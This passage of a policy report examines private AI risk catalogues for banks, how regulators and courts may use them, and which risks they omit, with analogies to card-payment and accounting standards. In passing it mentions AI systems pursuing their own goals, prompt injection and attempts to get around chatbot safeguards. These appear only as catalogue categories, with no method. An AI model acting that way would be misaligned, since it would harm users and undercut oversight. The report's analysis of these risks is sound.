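The framework's cross-references let a bank reuse its records, as FINOS's links to ISO/IEC 42001 do. KPMG lists the framework's main sources, which include guidance from US banking regulators, Singapore's guidelines on AI risk, the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. Reusing records saves work, which gives banks a reason to adopt the framework even if no authority requires it. But once they have organised their records around the 230 objectives, they would have to redo much of that work to switch to another list.

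One of those sources, SR 11-7, has already lost much of its relevance to generative AI. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued it in 2011 as guidance on the mathematical models that banks use, and this year they introduced new model-risk guidance that excludes generative AI and AI agents. A control that a bank justifies by citing SR 11-7 may still be sensible, but the bank can no longer rely on that citation to predict what a federal examiner will ask about a chatbot.

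### What examiners use

SR 11-7 also shows how guidance can gain force without becoming a regulation. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker. The article concludes that SR 11-7 carried "full supervisory expectation regardless of its label".

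That claim goes a little further than the Office's finding. The decision meant that the agencies should have reported SR 11-7 to Congress. But the Act's definition of a rule covers many policy statements that do not legally bind anyone, so the decision does not imply that a bank broke the law by departing from SR 11-7. The article does argue persuasively that examiners will keep asking how a bank controls its generative AI, whether or not they have official guidance. A bank may well use a private catalogue to answer them, so a lack of official guidance can make the catalogue more useful.

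For much of 2026 that silence was deliberate. Pape reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) that federal banking agencies spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite. On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners, which uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" for AI. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves with the document and says it creates no new regulatory expectations.

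The OCC built this framework from sixteen components of its own, such as permitted use, testing and vendor risk. In the executive summary, it tells examiners to use them alongside banks' existing risk practices and does not mention the Cyber Risk Institute or its 230 objectives. The Institute sorts risk by how much a company uses AI, while the OCC (2026) looks at the possible consequences, how much authority the bank has handed to the system, and how closely people oversee it. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. A bank with one such agent and little other AI might have few objectives to meet under the Institute's framework and still face hard questions from an OCC examiner.

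The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) accepts that the OCC's framework sets no enforceable standards, but adds that it gives banks insight into what examiners may consider, including testing and vendor management. Banks will probably read the framework for that reason. Its wording is tentative, however. A bank "may" document what a system is for, and its controls "could" increase with the consequences of failure. Sentences like these are hard to audit against, so a bank that wants something definite for its files might still turn to the Institute's objectives.

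State regulators offer a better test of Lowenstein Sandler's prediction, since the firm expected them to look to the framework. They supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, released questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The announcement presents the material as a resource for examining state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank companies (Targeted News Service). Comparing those questions with the private framework's 230 objectives would help show whether it has influenced state supervision. Shared wording would be better evidence than shared topics, because any competent list would cover testing and suppliers.

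Insurance regulators are also developing their own tool, although insurers are among the framework's intended users. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together the state regulators, has been testing questions about insurers' AI. Twelve states had taken part since March and had met almost weekly, according to minutes published by NAIC (2026). The timetable in NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluation* (2026) allowed for revision in the autumn and a decision on adoption in November. So within a year of the Treasury's release, supervisors in three parts of the financial system had produced their own examination material rather than simply giving examiners the Institute's framework, though they may have borrowed ideas from the Institute.

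Federal examiners also have less freedom than before to turn a missed objective into formal criticism. The OCC has revised its policies to concentrate on problems that materially affect a bank's soundness or its compliance with the law. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* explains that the agency may act against a large bank over practices that would not draw the same response at a community bank. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to withdraw the recent limits because of the risks from AI. While the limits remain, a bank with sound controls of its own can more safely ignore a private list.

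Regulators may also examine suppliers directly. The OCC (2026) has legal authority to examine certain services that outside companies provide to banks, and it often does so jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The American Bankers Association wants regulators to examine more suppliers. That would shift some of the work from banks' questionnaires to public officials, who can demand answers from a large provider when a small bank cannot.

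No examination finding or supplier contract is publicly known to rely on the 230 objectives. This is weak evidence that none does, because US bank examination reports are confidential and companies rarely publish their supplier contracts. A researcher could start with formal enforcement orders, which are generally public, and then ask suppliers for blank copies of the questionnaires that banks send them. So far, the documents show only the Treasury's endorsement and the advisers' predictions. The later steps are plausible, but nobody outside the banks and their regulators can say how common they are.

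### Reasonable care in court

A customer who sues a bank for negligence has to show that the bank took less care than a reasonable company would have. American courts often let both sides use industry practice and voluntary standards as evidence, but do not treat them as conclusive. The best-known case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner responsible because an entire industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

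A bank could therefore meet all 230 AI objectives and still lose a lawsuit if they left out something obvious, while a bank that ignored them could win by showing that its own controls were good. FTI Consulting's warning about lawsuits is most convincing for a bank that adopts only some of the objectives, which can be more awkward to defend than a reasoned decision to use something else. If the bank records on the Institute's questionnaire that it uses AI throughout its business, then skips objectives for that stage of adoption without giving a reason, a customer's lawyer may be able to obtain the record and show it to a jury.

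A body that writes a poor standard can sometimes be liable as well. A patient in New Jersey contracted HIV from a blood transfusion in 1984, when the American Association of Blood Banks was advising its members against an additional screening test. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), the state's Supreme Court held that the association had owed the patient a duty of care and upheld a verdict against the association. Courts in other cases have refused to impose such a duty on private standard-setters, so someone harmed by a bad AI catalogue could not count on the same result. But the case gives a consortium one reason to consider people outside its membership.

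### How the payment card standard became law

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) has already gone through the whole process. It sets rules for protecting card details, such as a ban on storing the security code after a payment is authorized. Visa, Mastercard and other card networks agreed on the first version in 2004, and in 2006 five networks set up a council to maintain it.

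A shop that takes cards has no contract with that council. The networks bind the banks that process card payments, those banks bind the shops, and the shops have to manage the outside companies that handle card data for them. A shop can refuse only by giving up card payments, which few can afford.

The shoe retailer Genesco paid about $13 million under this arrangement. After criminals broke into its payment network in 2010, Visa collected that sum from the two banks that processed Genesco's payments, and the banks used their contracts to recover it from Genesco. No public authority had imposed the penalty, but Genesco had to pay it before contesting it. Genesco sued Visa in 2013 to get the money back, arguing that Visa had no valid basis for the charges.

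State legislatures later used the standard in different ways. A 2007 Minnesota law copied one of the standard's central ideas, the limit on keeping sensitive card data, and made companies that broke the limit repay card issuers for the costs of a breach. In 2009 Nevada went further and required businesses that accept cards to comply with the current version of the standard. The council can therefore change what Nevada law requires by publishing a new version, much as a consortium can change a contract with an "as amended" clause. A 2010 Washington law lets card issuers recover some of their costs from companies that fail to protect card data. Nevada and Washington also reduced the liability of businesses that complied.

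PCI DSS took about five years to go from its first common version to being named in a state law. AI catalogues may not become binding as quickly, or at all, because nobody in AI has the card networks' position. The networks control a service that almost every shop needs, and they can charge the banks for a failure. The Cyber Risk Institute can't fine a bank or cut it off from anything. Its framework depends on many separate decisions by buyers, auditors and examiners, so it will probably bind some suppliers tightly and hardly affect others. The situation would be closer to that of PCI DSS if a few large banks or cloud companies all put the same catalogue into their standard contracts.

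### Hospitals and the Joint Commission

In health care, an accreditor could provide that kind of pressure. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry consortium of hospitals, technology companies and other organisations, writes guidance on medical AI. In 2025 it began working with the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most US hospitals. That September they published guidance on the responsible use of AI. Its seven elements include governance, patient privacy, quality monitoring, bias checks and confidential reporting of safety problems. They also planned detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification.

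The guidance is voluntary too, and a hospital that ignores it keeps its accreditation. The Joint Commission's involvement matters because federal law lets the government accept accreditation from an approved body as proof that a hospital meets most of the conditions of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. If the Joint Commission made part of the AI guidance an accreditation requirement, a hospital that refused to follow it would have to find another accreditor or ask for a government inspection. Either would take time and money, and without either, the hospital would risk losing its Medicare income.

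AI vendors could feel the effects sooner. The coalition has designed a model card, a standard summary in which a developer describes what a medical AI system is for, how it was tested and where it may fail. A hospital can ask for a completed card before it buys. Large vendors already have staff who produce such documents, but a small one may have to take people off product work to write them. A card with honest test results would still serve patients better than a sales brochure.

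Officials from the Food and Drug Administration and the federal office for health information technology were non-voting members of the coalition's board until 2024, when they left after Republican members of Congress raised concerns about conflicts of interest. In October 2025 Jim O'Neill, then the Trump administration's deputy health secretary, told Politico that the health department did not support the coalition, which he compared to a cartel. Critics feared that large hospitals and technology companies would write rules that kept start-ups out. Brian Anderson, the coalition's chief executive, has answered that the coalition is voluntary, does not want to regulate anyone, and has start-ups among its members.

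Voluntary guidance can't keep a start-up out of the market, and start-ups that are members have some chance to object to a draft. But Anderson's answer covers only what the coalition itself can do. Hospitals and the Joint Commission can make the coalition's documents compulsory even though it has no regulatory power. To support the cartel charge, a critic would have to identify a requirement that burdens small vendors without protecting patients, and show that larger members pushed for it.

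### Federal purchasing rules

The US government buys so much technology that it alone could turn a private catalogue into a common contract term. In 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which directs federal purchasing, mostly wrote its own terms instead.

The US Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, told agencies to write several protections into their contracts. Suppliers may not use non-public government data to train commercial AI systems without explicit consent. Agencies should be able to move their data and models to another supplier, and the supplier should tell an agency before it adds new AI features to a system. FINOS recommends similar advance notice in its version-pinning control, which suggests that a public buyer can get this protection without adopting a private catalogue.

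A second memorandum, M-26-04, followed in December and covered large language models. It carried out President Trump's order that such models be truthful and ideologically neutral, and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures. Suppliers must provide an acceptable-use policy, documentation for the model or system, user instructions, and a way to report bad outputs. Neither memorandum makes compliance with a consortium's catalogue a condition of sale.

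A private standard can still become binding through an individual purchase. Circular A-119, a long-standing federal policy, tells agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of government-only ones where practical, in purchasing as well as regulation. An agency could ask for ISO/IEC 42001 certification in a tender on that basis. A supplier therefore has to read the tender and the contract, not just the general rules, to know whether a private standard binds it.

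## Checking which risks a catalogue leaves out

A supplier can follow every control in a catalogue and still do nothing about a risk the drafters left out. Readers can easily miss such a gap because there is no entry to criticise. The usual way to find gaps is to match the catalogue's entries against a longer list that the industry did not write, then count the risks on that list that have no match.

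After counting the gaps in a catalogue, a reviewer has the harder job of working out why each one exists. A list of software security flaws has no reason to cover unemployment, so someone who only counts gaps will end up suspecting every specialised document.

### A reference list from outside the industry

The best candidate for the longer list is the AI Risk Repository, a public database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) run with colleagues elsewhere. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024, updated March 2026) searched more than 17,000 records, asked experts for suggestions, and found 74 documents that classify AI risks. They extracted 1,725 risks from these documents and sorted them into seven domains, such as "privacy and security", and 24 subdomains.

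The documents cover an average of eight of the 24 subdomains, with a range from one to twenty. Socioeconomic and environmental harm and safety failures in AI systems each appear in more than three-quarters of the documents. Only 7% cover the risks of many AI systems interacting, and 3% cover the welfare of AI systems. A consortium's catalogue is therefore more unusual if it leaves out socioeconomic and environmental harm than if it leaves out AI welfare.

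The reference list needs the same authorship check as the catalogues. Most of its authors work at universities, but one also works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, and two work at the company Harmony Intelligence. Industry also influences the material. McCarron notes in *New Updates to the MIT AI Risk Repository* that the nine frameworks MIT added in December 2025 came partly from industry reports.

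The repository also does not record how likely or how serious each risk is, so an empty subdomain could be trivial. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way. They also left out lists made for a single sector. Financial regulators worry, for example, that banks relying on the same few models could make the same mistake at once. FINOS has no entry on this and MIT has no separate subdomain for it, so a comparison of the two would miss it.

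### Three catalogues against 24 subdomains

Anyone matching risks between catalogues should read the definitions as well as the titles. Slattery and colleagues warn that people use the same name for different risks. "Privacy", for instance, can mean that a model leaks its training data or that a government spies on its citizens. FINOS illustrates its entry "Inadequate System Alignment" with fairly ordinary failures, such as an assistant that leaves out an exception when it explains who can get a loan, although the title suggests an AI system pursuing goals of its own.

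The table compares three catalogues with MIT's subdomains: version 2 of the FINOS framework, the first release of MLCommons' AILuminate chatbot test, and OWASP's 2026 list for applications built on language models. The marks are this report's own reading of the published material and do not come from MIT or the three bodies. "Yes" means a catalogue covers most of the subdomain, and "Part" means it covers a piece of it or mentions it as an effect of something else. Attacks on a company's own AI count under security even if the attacker wants to commit fraud.

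| MIT domain | Subdomain | FINOS | AILuminate | OWASP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination | Yes | No | Part |
| | Toxic content | Part | Yes | Part |
| | Unequal performance across groups | Part | No | No |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Attacks on AI systems | Yes | Part | Yes |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information | Yes | Part | Yes |
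| | Loss of a shared reality | No | No | No |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and surveillance at scale | No | No | No |
| | Cyberattacks and weapons | No | Yes | No |
| | Fraud and manipulation | No | Yes | No |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance | Yes | Part | Part |
| | Loss of human agency | No | No | No |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power | No | No | No |
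| | Inequality and worse jobs | Part | No | No |
| | Devaluation of human work | Part | Part | No |
| | Competitive races | No | No | No |
| | Governance failure | No | No | No |
| | Environmental harm | No | No | No |
| AI system safety and failures | AI pursuing its own goals | Part | No | Part |
| | Dangerous capabilities | No | No | No |
| | Unreliable performance | Yes | No | Part |
| | Lack of transparency | Yes | No | No |
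| | AI welfare and rights | No | No | No |
| | Multi-agent risks | Yes | No | No |
| Total | Yes / Part / No | 8 / 5 / 11 | 4 / 4 / 16 | 3 / 5 / 16 |

A second reader would probably change a few of these marks. The FINOS column uses the current wording of the 23 risks that were probably in version 2. Version 3 added malicious plug-ins, which count as a security risk, so including them would not change the marks. OWASP gets partial credit for overreliance because its 2025 edition discussed it under misinformation. AILuminate gets no credit for discrimination, although it tests for hate speech, because its developers say the test leaves out bias. The subdomains have no numbers here because the paper and the project's web page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, swap the numbers of two of them.

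FINOS fully covers eight subdomains, which is MIT's average for all 74 documents, and one of them is multi-agent risk, which few others cover. But its emphasis is uneven, with eight of its 23 risks concerning attacks on AI systems. OWASP is even more concentrated. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists ten entries, seven of which are about security flaws or leaks.

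Nine subdomains are missing from all three catalogues, and four of them are in one domain, socioeconomic and environmental harm. Checking that domain's six subdomains against each catalogue found no coverage in 15 of 18 cases and partial coverage (marked "Part") in the other three. Two of the "Part" marks are for entries on copyright, and the third is for a remark by FINOS that biased marketing can "perpetuate wealth gaps". Most documents in the MIT collection discuss this domain, so this gap needs an explanation more than the others do.

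### Who suffers the missing harms

Drafters may leave out some harms because other people will suffer them. A rough test is to compare a catalogue's coverage of five harms that fall mainly on the company using the AI with its coverage of five that fall mainly on other people. The first five could be attacks, false information, overreliance by staff, unreliable performance and a lack of transparency. The second five could be discrimination, job loss, market concentration, environmental damage and loss of human control, meaning AI that pursues its own goals.

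| Harms | Yes | Part | No |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five that fall mainly on the user company | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Five that fall mainly on outsiders | 1 | 4 | 10 |

So harms to outsiders are missing much more often, though the size of the gap depends partly on the choice of examples. If "loss of human control" meant loss of human agency, the number of missing harms to outsiders would rise from ten to twelve.

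AILuminate complicates this explanation because most of its twelve hazards are harms to the public, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, and weapons that kill indiscriminately. A single chatbot answer could contribute to any of these harms, and somebody could often point to a victim, whereas no single answer destroys an occupation or makes one company too powerful. The three catalogues seem to leave out gradual harms spread over many people, more than harms to outsiders in general.

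The law also seems to affect which harms the catalogues include. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI development, describes AILuminate's hazards as mostly activities that are already illegal. FINOS includes discrimination against borrowers and lists its consequences as penalties and lawsuits first, then damage to the bank's reputation, then harm to customers. Its copyright entry covers banks that might be sued but omits writers who might lose income. FINOS advises banks to act on fairness and other questions of responsible AI "to the extent required by applicable regulations".

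This helps a legislator predict what an industry catalogue will cover. When the law makes a company pay for harm to outsiders, a consortium writing a catalogue for that company has a reason to include that harm. When no law does so, the legislator should expect a gap, and should not cite the catalogue as a reason that no law is needed.

### Four explanations for a gap

Drafters might leave a risk out because it is outside their declared scope, they cannot measure it, they fear that writing it down will create legal liability, or including it would hurt their members' business. The table rates how well each explanation fits the nine subdomains that all three catalogues omit (two related ones share a row) and AILuminate's omission of bias. These ratings are judgements, not findings about anyone's motives.

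| Missing harm | Scope | Measurement | Liability | Industry interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias (AILuminate only) | Weak | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Disinformation at scale and loss of a shared reality | Strong, except for AILuminate | Fair | Weak | Fair |
| Loss of human agency | Fair | Strong | Weak | Fair |
| Concentration of power | Fair | Weak | Fair | Strong for vendors, weak for banks |
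| Competitive races | Strong | Fair | Fair | Strong for developers |
| Governance failure | Strong | Fair | Weak | Fair |
| Environmental harm | Strong for OWASP, fair for the others | Weak | Weak | Fair |
| Dangerous capabilities | Strong for FINOS and OWASP | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| AI welfare and rights | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak |

A catalogue's declared scope explains more of its gaps than anything else. OWASP (2026) presents its list as a guide to security risks, which do not include job loss. OWASP also has a separate list for AI agents. According to Respan, an AI software company, OWASP moves a risk to that list once a model can act using tools and memory. A buyer who reads only the first list would therefore find gaps that the second already fills.

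But scope justifies an omission only if the drafters apply it evenly. OWASP's list has no entry for bias, yet it includes misinformation, which can happen without an attacker or a security flaw. If the list covers ordinary wrong answers, it is not obvious why it leaves out ordinary discriminatory ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* mentions bias as one possible result of prompt injection, in which someone's input makes a model behave in ways its developer did not intend.

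OWASP also checked its 2026 ranking against thousands of real security incidents. This is a useful test of the order of the entries, but it cannot reveal a missing harm that nobody records as a security incident. For example, the data is unlikely to include a rejected loan applicant.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence on measurement, and it lists the risks it leaves out. It describes environmental impact as "untestable" and bias as "unlisted". Environmental impact is untestable only by the paper's own method, which sends prompts to a chatbot and grades the replies. Anyone with access to the hardware can measure its electricity use, and MLCommons already publishes power measurements for some of the machines in its speed tests.

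Bias is harder to measure. A group working with MLCommons has been trying to do it with pairs of prompts that differ only in gender, such as one about a girl who does ballet and one about a boy who does. Software compares how positive the two replies are. The group limited the test to stereotypes about men and women in American English to keep the work manageable. A chatbot could do well on such a test and still treat people differently by race or age, so there was a fair reason not to publish a score quickly.

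However, MLCommons accepted crude measurements elsewhere. In its category for specialised advice, a reply to a medical question passes if it includes a disclaimer, and graders are told not to check whether the advice is correct. Ghosh and colleagues also admit that errors by the automatic grader were the largest source of uncertainty they had observed. Since MLCommons accepted these limitations, the difficulty of measuring bias does not fully explain why it postponed that category. It kept the same list of hazards when it later built a test of how well chatbots resist attempts to get around their safeguards.

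Political disinformation is an even clearer omission from AILuminate. The benchmark's hazards cover false claims that damage a living person's reputation, and advice on how to vote, but not political propaganda in general. A tester could ask a chatbot for fifty fake posts about a candidate as easily as for a racist joke, so neither its scope nor the difficulty of measurement explains the gap. The most likely reason is that political lies are often legal, especially in the United States. Developers may also have been reluctant to have their products graded on politics, but the published paper contains no evidence of this.

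Fear of liability is a poor general explanation for what the catalogues leave out. A company might worry that a written list of risks would help a claimant prove that it knew about them. If that worry had guided the drafting, the most heavily litigated subjects should be missing, but FINOS includes privacy, discrimination and copyright, and AILuminate includes copyright, defamation and self-harm. Liability may have affected how the drafters treated a risk more than whether they listed it, and the rule about medical disclaimers looks like an example.

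Legal caution is a more plausible reason for leaving out two subjects. A published bias score could become evidence in a discrimination case against the developer or its customers. Competition law also requires competing companies to be careful when they discuss market shares or agree to slow down a race. Their lawyers might well advise them to avoid both subjects even if every member wanted to address them.

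Market concentration is also useful for testing industry interest, because the members of FINOS want different things. Banks would benefit from an entry on it, since they have to buy from a few large suppliers, but those suppliers are also members and would not benefit. FINOS discusses dependence on a single model provider as a cause of outages, but not as a question of power or price. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, FINOS said that a separate project, Common Cloud Controls, helps with concentration risk by setting the same controls across the major cloud providers. That may make it easier for a bank to switch providers, but it doesn't address the public's side of the problem, such as small companies being unable to compete with those providers.

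### When scope and interest point the same way

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, works on one of the subjects the three catalogues omit. It describes its focus as "risks to public safety and critical infrastructure" from advanced AI. In practice it concentrates on the danger that models will help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or attack computer systems.

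That choice is reasonable because these harms could kill a great many people, and developers can test for them before anyone else has the model. The tests can contain dangerous information, which is better shared among a few organisations than published. A bank that buys a chatbot cannot do this testing, so it makes sense to leave it to developers.

The choice is also convenient for the Forum's members. In most of these scenarios the wrongdoer is a terrorist or a hostile state, and the developer is trying to stop them. With copyright, lost jobs and market power, the harm can come from the product working as intended and selling well. Testing for weapons risks is also expensive, and a large developer can afford it more easily than a new competitor. If lawmakers come to think of AI safety as mainly about weapons and hacking, they may give less attention to other risks. The people Wei and colleagues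 interviewed mentioned this kind of agenda-setting more often than any other channel of influence.

The argument from interest has a weakness. A serious finding about biological weapons could force a developer to delay or withhold a model, which may hurt its business more than an entry on copyright would. A purely self-interested group might have chosen a safer subject. One would expect the Forum's list of topics both from conscientious experts and from companies protecting their business, so the list alone can't show which they are.

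To tell whether an omission reflects the Forum's scope or its members' interests, a critic has to look for a missing risk that falls within the declared scope. Public safety and critical infrastructure plausibly include the risk that hospitals, banks and power companies will all depend on the same few models, and that one faulty update will disrupt them together. The remedy might be stricter duties on the Forum's own members, or customers spreading their business among more suppliers. If the Forum studied attacks on infrastructure for years but refused to study this risk, its scope would not explain the refusal.

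A consortium's refusal to include a risk in its catalogue would not prove capture unless the drafting record showed that a member who would have to pay for the remedy got a workable entry removed. By contrast, drafters working to a narrow remit set its limits early, apply them equally to risks that are expensive and cheap to remedy, and tell readers what the catalogue leaves out.

Ghosh and colleagues list bias and environmental impact among AILuminate's limitations and acknowledge that there was no public comment period, yet they introduce it as the "first comprehensive industry-standard benchmark". They also propose a good check for any benchmark, asking whether a reasonable person relying on it would believe it covers something it does not. Many buyers who read "comprehensive" would assume that AILuminate covered discrimination.

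### Topics removed by government order

Governments also order that risks be left out. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many companies use. According to the web page that accompanies NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), the revision is meant to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026 the page still listed the revision as "in progress".

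NIST has meanwhile published drafts on other subjects:

- In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft on AI and cybersecurity, the Cyber AI Profile, and took comments until 30 January 2026, the National Law Review reported.
- In July 2026 it released draft guidance and templates for the documents that AI developers publish about their systems, with comments due by 16 September. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) explains that NIST will pass the final draft to a standards body.

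The order's effect will depend on how broadly NIST reads it. In one heading of its 2023 framework, NIST asks companies to give priority to diversity, equity and inclusion in their workforce. In other passages, it asks them to manage harmful bias in the AI itself. NIST could delete the heading and keep those passages. If it read the order as covering every related risk, the deletions could affect six of MIT's 24 subdomains, including unfair discrimination, disinformation and environmental harm.

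NIST's summary of the order names only the main framework, so it is also unclear what will happen to NIST AI 600-1, the 2024 companion document on generative AI. Environmental impacts are one of the companion document's twelve risk categories, as the contents list in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance* shows.

The change would also affect industry catalogues. FINOS's *Regulatory References* links its risks to the twelve categories in NIST AI 600-1, and the Cyber Risk Institute wrote its control objectives under NIST's headings. If NIST deletes a subject that the Institute has left out, comparing the Institute's objectives with NIST's list will no longer reveal the omission.

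Deletions ordered by the White House would count as capture only if companies had asked for them and the request had made a difference. The order is at least public, with a date and an office responsible for it, so voters and a later administration can reverse it. An omission by a consortium seldom leaves such a clear record. A buyer who uses NIST's framework to check a private catalogue should keep a copy of the 2023 edition and compare the catalogue with both that edition and whatever replaces it.

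## Whose interests prevailed in accounting standards

Few AI consortia publish enough of their drafting history to show who got what they wanted. The writing of accounting standards is much better documented. Private boards have written these standards for decades, and researchers can compare published drafts with final rules, read the letters companies sent, and see what those companies did once the rules took effect.

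In accounting, "preparers" are the companies that must produce financial statements under the standards. They care about the wording of the standards because a change in how they measure profit can affect a share price, a loan agreement or a chief executive's bonus. Investors rely on the same statements, but few read draft standards.

### How private boards came to write binding rules

Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) power over listed companies' accounts in the 1930s, and the SEC left most of the detail to the accounting profession. Two committees of accountants set the standards before the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) took over in 1973. The 1972 study that recommended the new board called for its tie to public accountants to "remain strong", according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards*.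 FASB is a private non-profit body, but US-listed companies have to follow its standards because the SEC enforces them.

The SEC can also overrule FASB, so Horngren, in *Regulating financial reporting*, called it a myth that the private sector sets accounting standards by itself. Members of Congress have complained that the SEC gives FASB too much power, but *Securities and Exchange Commission and Financial Accounting Standards Board*, which uses a mathematical model, suggests that the SEC may have delegated too little.

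The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which began work in London in 2001, has no regulator of its own to back its standards. Listed companies in the EU have had to use its standards since 2005, but each standard takes effect there only after the EU endorses it. The table also includes the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies.

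| Body | Who appoints its members | Who pays | Who can block its rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FASB | Trustees of a private foundation | Listed companies, through a compulsory fee, plus income from publications | The SEC |
| IASB | Trustees of a private foundation | Contributions from countries, companies and audit firms, plus income from publications | Each country or region that uses the standards |
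| PCAOB | The SEC | Listed companies and broker-dealers, through a compulsory fee | The SEC |

FASB used to depend partly on donations from companies and audit firms, as the IASB still does. In 2001 the IASB's parent foundation asked the energy company Enron for money. An auditor at Arthur Andersen, Enron's audit firm, wrote in an email that an Enron executive wanted to know whether a donation would give Enron any access to the rule-making process. The email became public after Enron collapsed, and in 2002 Congress replaced FASB's donations with the compulsory fee.

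Even a board with secure funding depends on outsiders' knowledge. Ramanna (2015), in *Thin Political Markets*, estimates that between five and 50 people in the world are truly expert on a typical accounting issue, and that they usually have the most money at stake. Hardly anyone else pays attention, so they meet little opposition, which makes accounting a thin political market. Regulators in other fields can hire outside experts to check what an industry tells them. Ramanna argues that this works badly in accounting because the most useful knowledge comes from doing the job, so a professor who has never run an audit lacks it.

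Politicians are unlikely to intervene in setting accounting standards. *Why Do Politicians Intervene in Accounting Regulation?* quotes the accounting historian Stephen Zeff's view that legislators "typically know nothing, and could not care less" about the standards. But politicians did intervene in each of the three disputes described next.

### Stock options, 1993 to 2004

A stock option lets an employee buy the company's shares later at a fixed price. Under a 1972 rule, a company generally recorded a cost only if the share price was above that fixed price on the day it granted the option. Most companies set the two prices equal, so they recorded no cost. A company that granted employees a million options worth $8 each had given them $8 million in value, but it reported the same profit as if it had given them nothing.

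In June 1993 FASB proposed that companies estimate the value of options when they granted them and deduct it from profit. In the example, the deduction would be $2 million a year. Technology companies opposed the plan because they paid many of their staff in options, and the largest audit firms sided with them. Opponents argued that nobody could value such options reliably, and that lower reported profits would make it harder for young companies to raise money. Some investors, including Warren Buffett, supported FASB.

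FASB received more than 1,700 letters on the proposal, and employees of technology companies held a rally in California. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution urging FASB to drop it. Senator Joseph Lieberman, who had sponsored the resolution, later introduced a bill that would have required the SEC to approve every new standard. The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, advised FASB to back down, and later described that advice as his biggest mistake in office.

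In December 1994, FASB gave up on requiring companies to deduct the cost of options. The standard it issued in October 1995 encouraged the deduction but let companies report the cost in the notes to their accounts instead, and almost all of them did. FASB explained in the standard that it had compromised because the dispute had come to threaten private standard-setting, not because it had changed its mind about the accounting.

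This case comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's three-part test for capture. FASB's own conclusion that options are a cost provides a benchmark, the final text moved away from it, and companies campaigned openly for the change. A careful investor could still find the figures in the notes, which counts in the companies' favour, but how hard they fought to use notes suggests they did not think notes were equivalent to a deduction from profit.

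Ten years later, FASB did require companies to deduct the cost of stock options. After the accounting scandals at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, hundreds of companies began to deduct it voluntarily, and the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large pension funds, endorsed a requirement. The IASB adopted one in February 2004. FASB proposed its own the next month and received more than 14,000 letters. In July the House of Representatives voted 312 to 111 to limit the deduction to options held by a company's top five executives, but the Senate never took up the bill, and FASB issued the requirement in December.

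Several things had changed by then, including public anger at executives, better organised investors, the IASB's decision and FASB's new source of money. One reversal cannot show which mattered most. Companies also reduced the effect on their reported profits. Many let employees' existing options vest early so that the remaining cost would never be deducted from profit, and technology companies still often publish an "adjusted" profit that leaves out pay in shares.

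### Goodwill, 1999 to 2001

When one company buys another, it usually pays more than the value of the target's assets minus its debts. Accountants call the excess goodwill. In Ramanna's example, someone pays $100,000 for a coffee shop with assets of $75,000 and debts of $30,000, so the goodwill is $55,000.

Until 2001, American companies had two ways to account for an acquisition. Under the "purchase" method, the buyer recorded the goodwill and deducted part of it from profit each year for up to 40 years. Under "pooling", the two companies added their accounts together, so no goodwill appeared and later profits looked higher. A merger had to meet certain conditions to qualify for pooling, and companies sometimes paid a lot to meet them. *The Implications of Unverifiable Fair-Value Accounting* (Ramanna, 2007) cites an estimate that AT&T paid between $50 million and $500 million to qualify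 when it bought the computer maker NCR.

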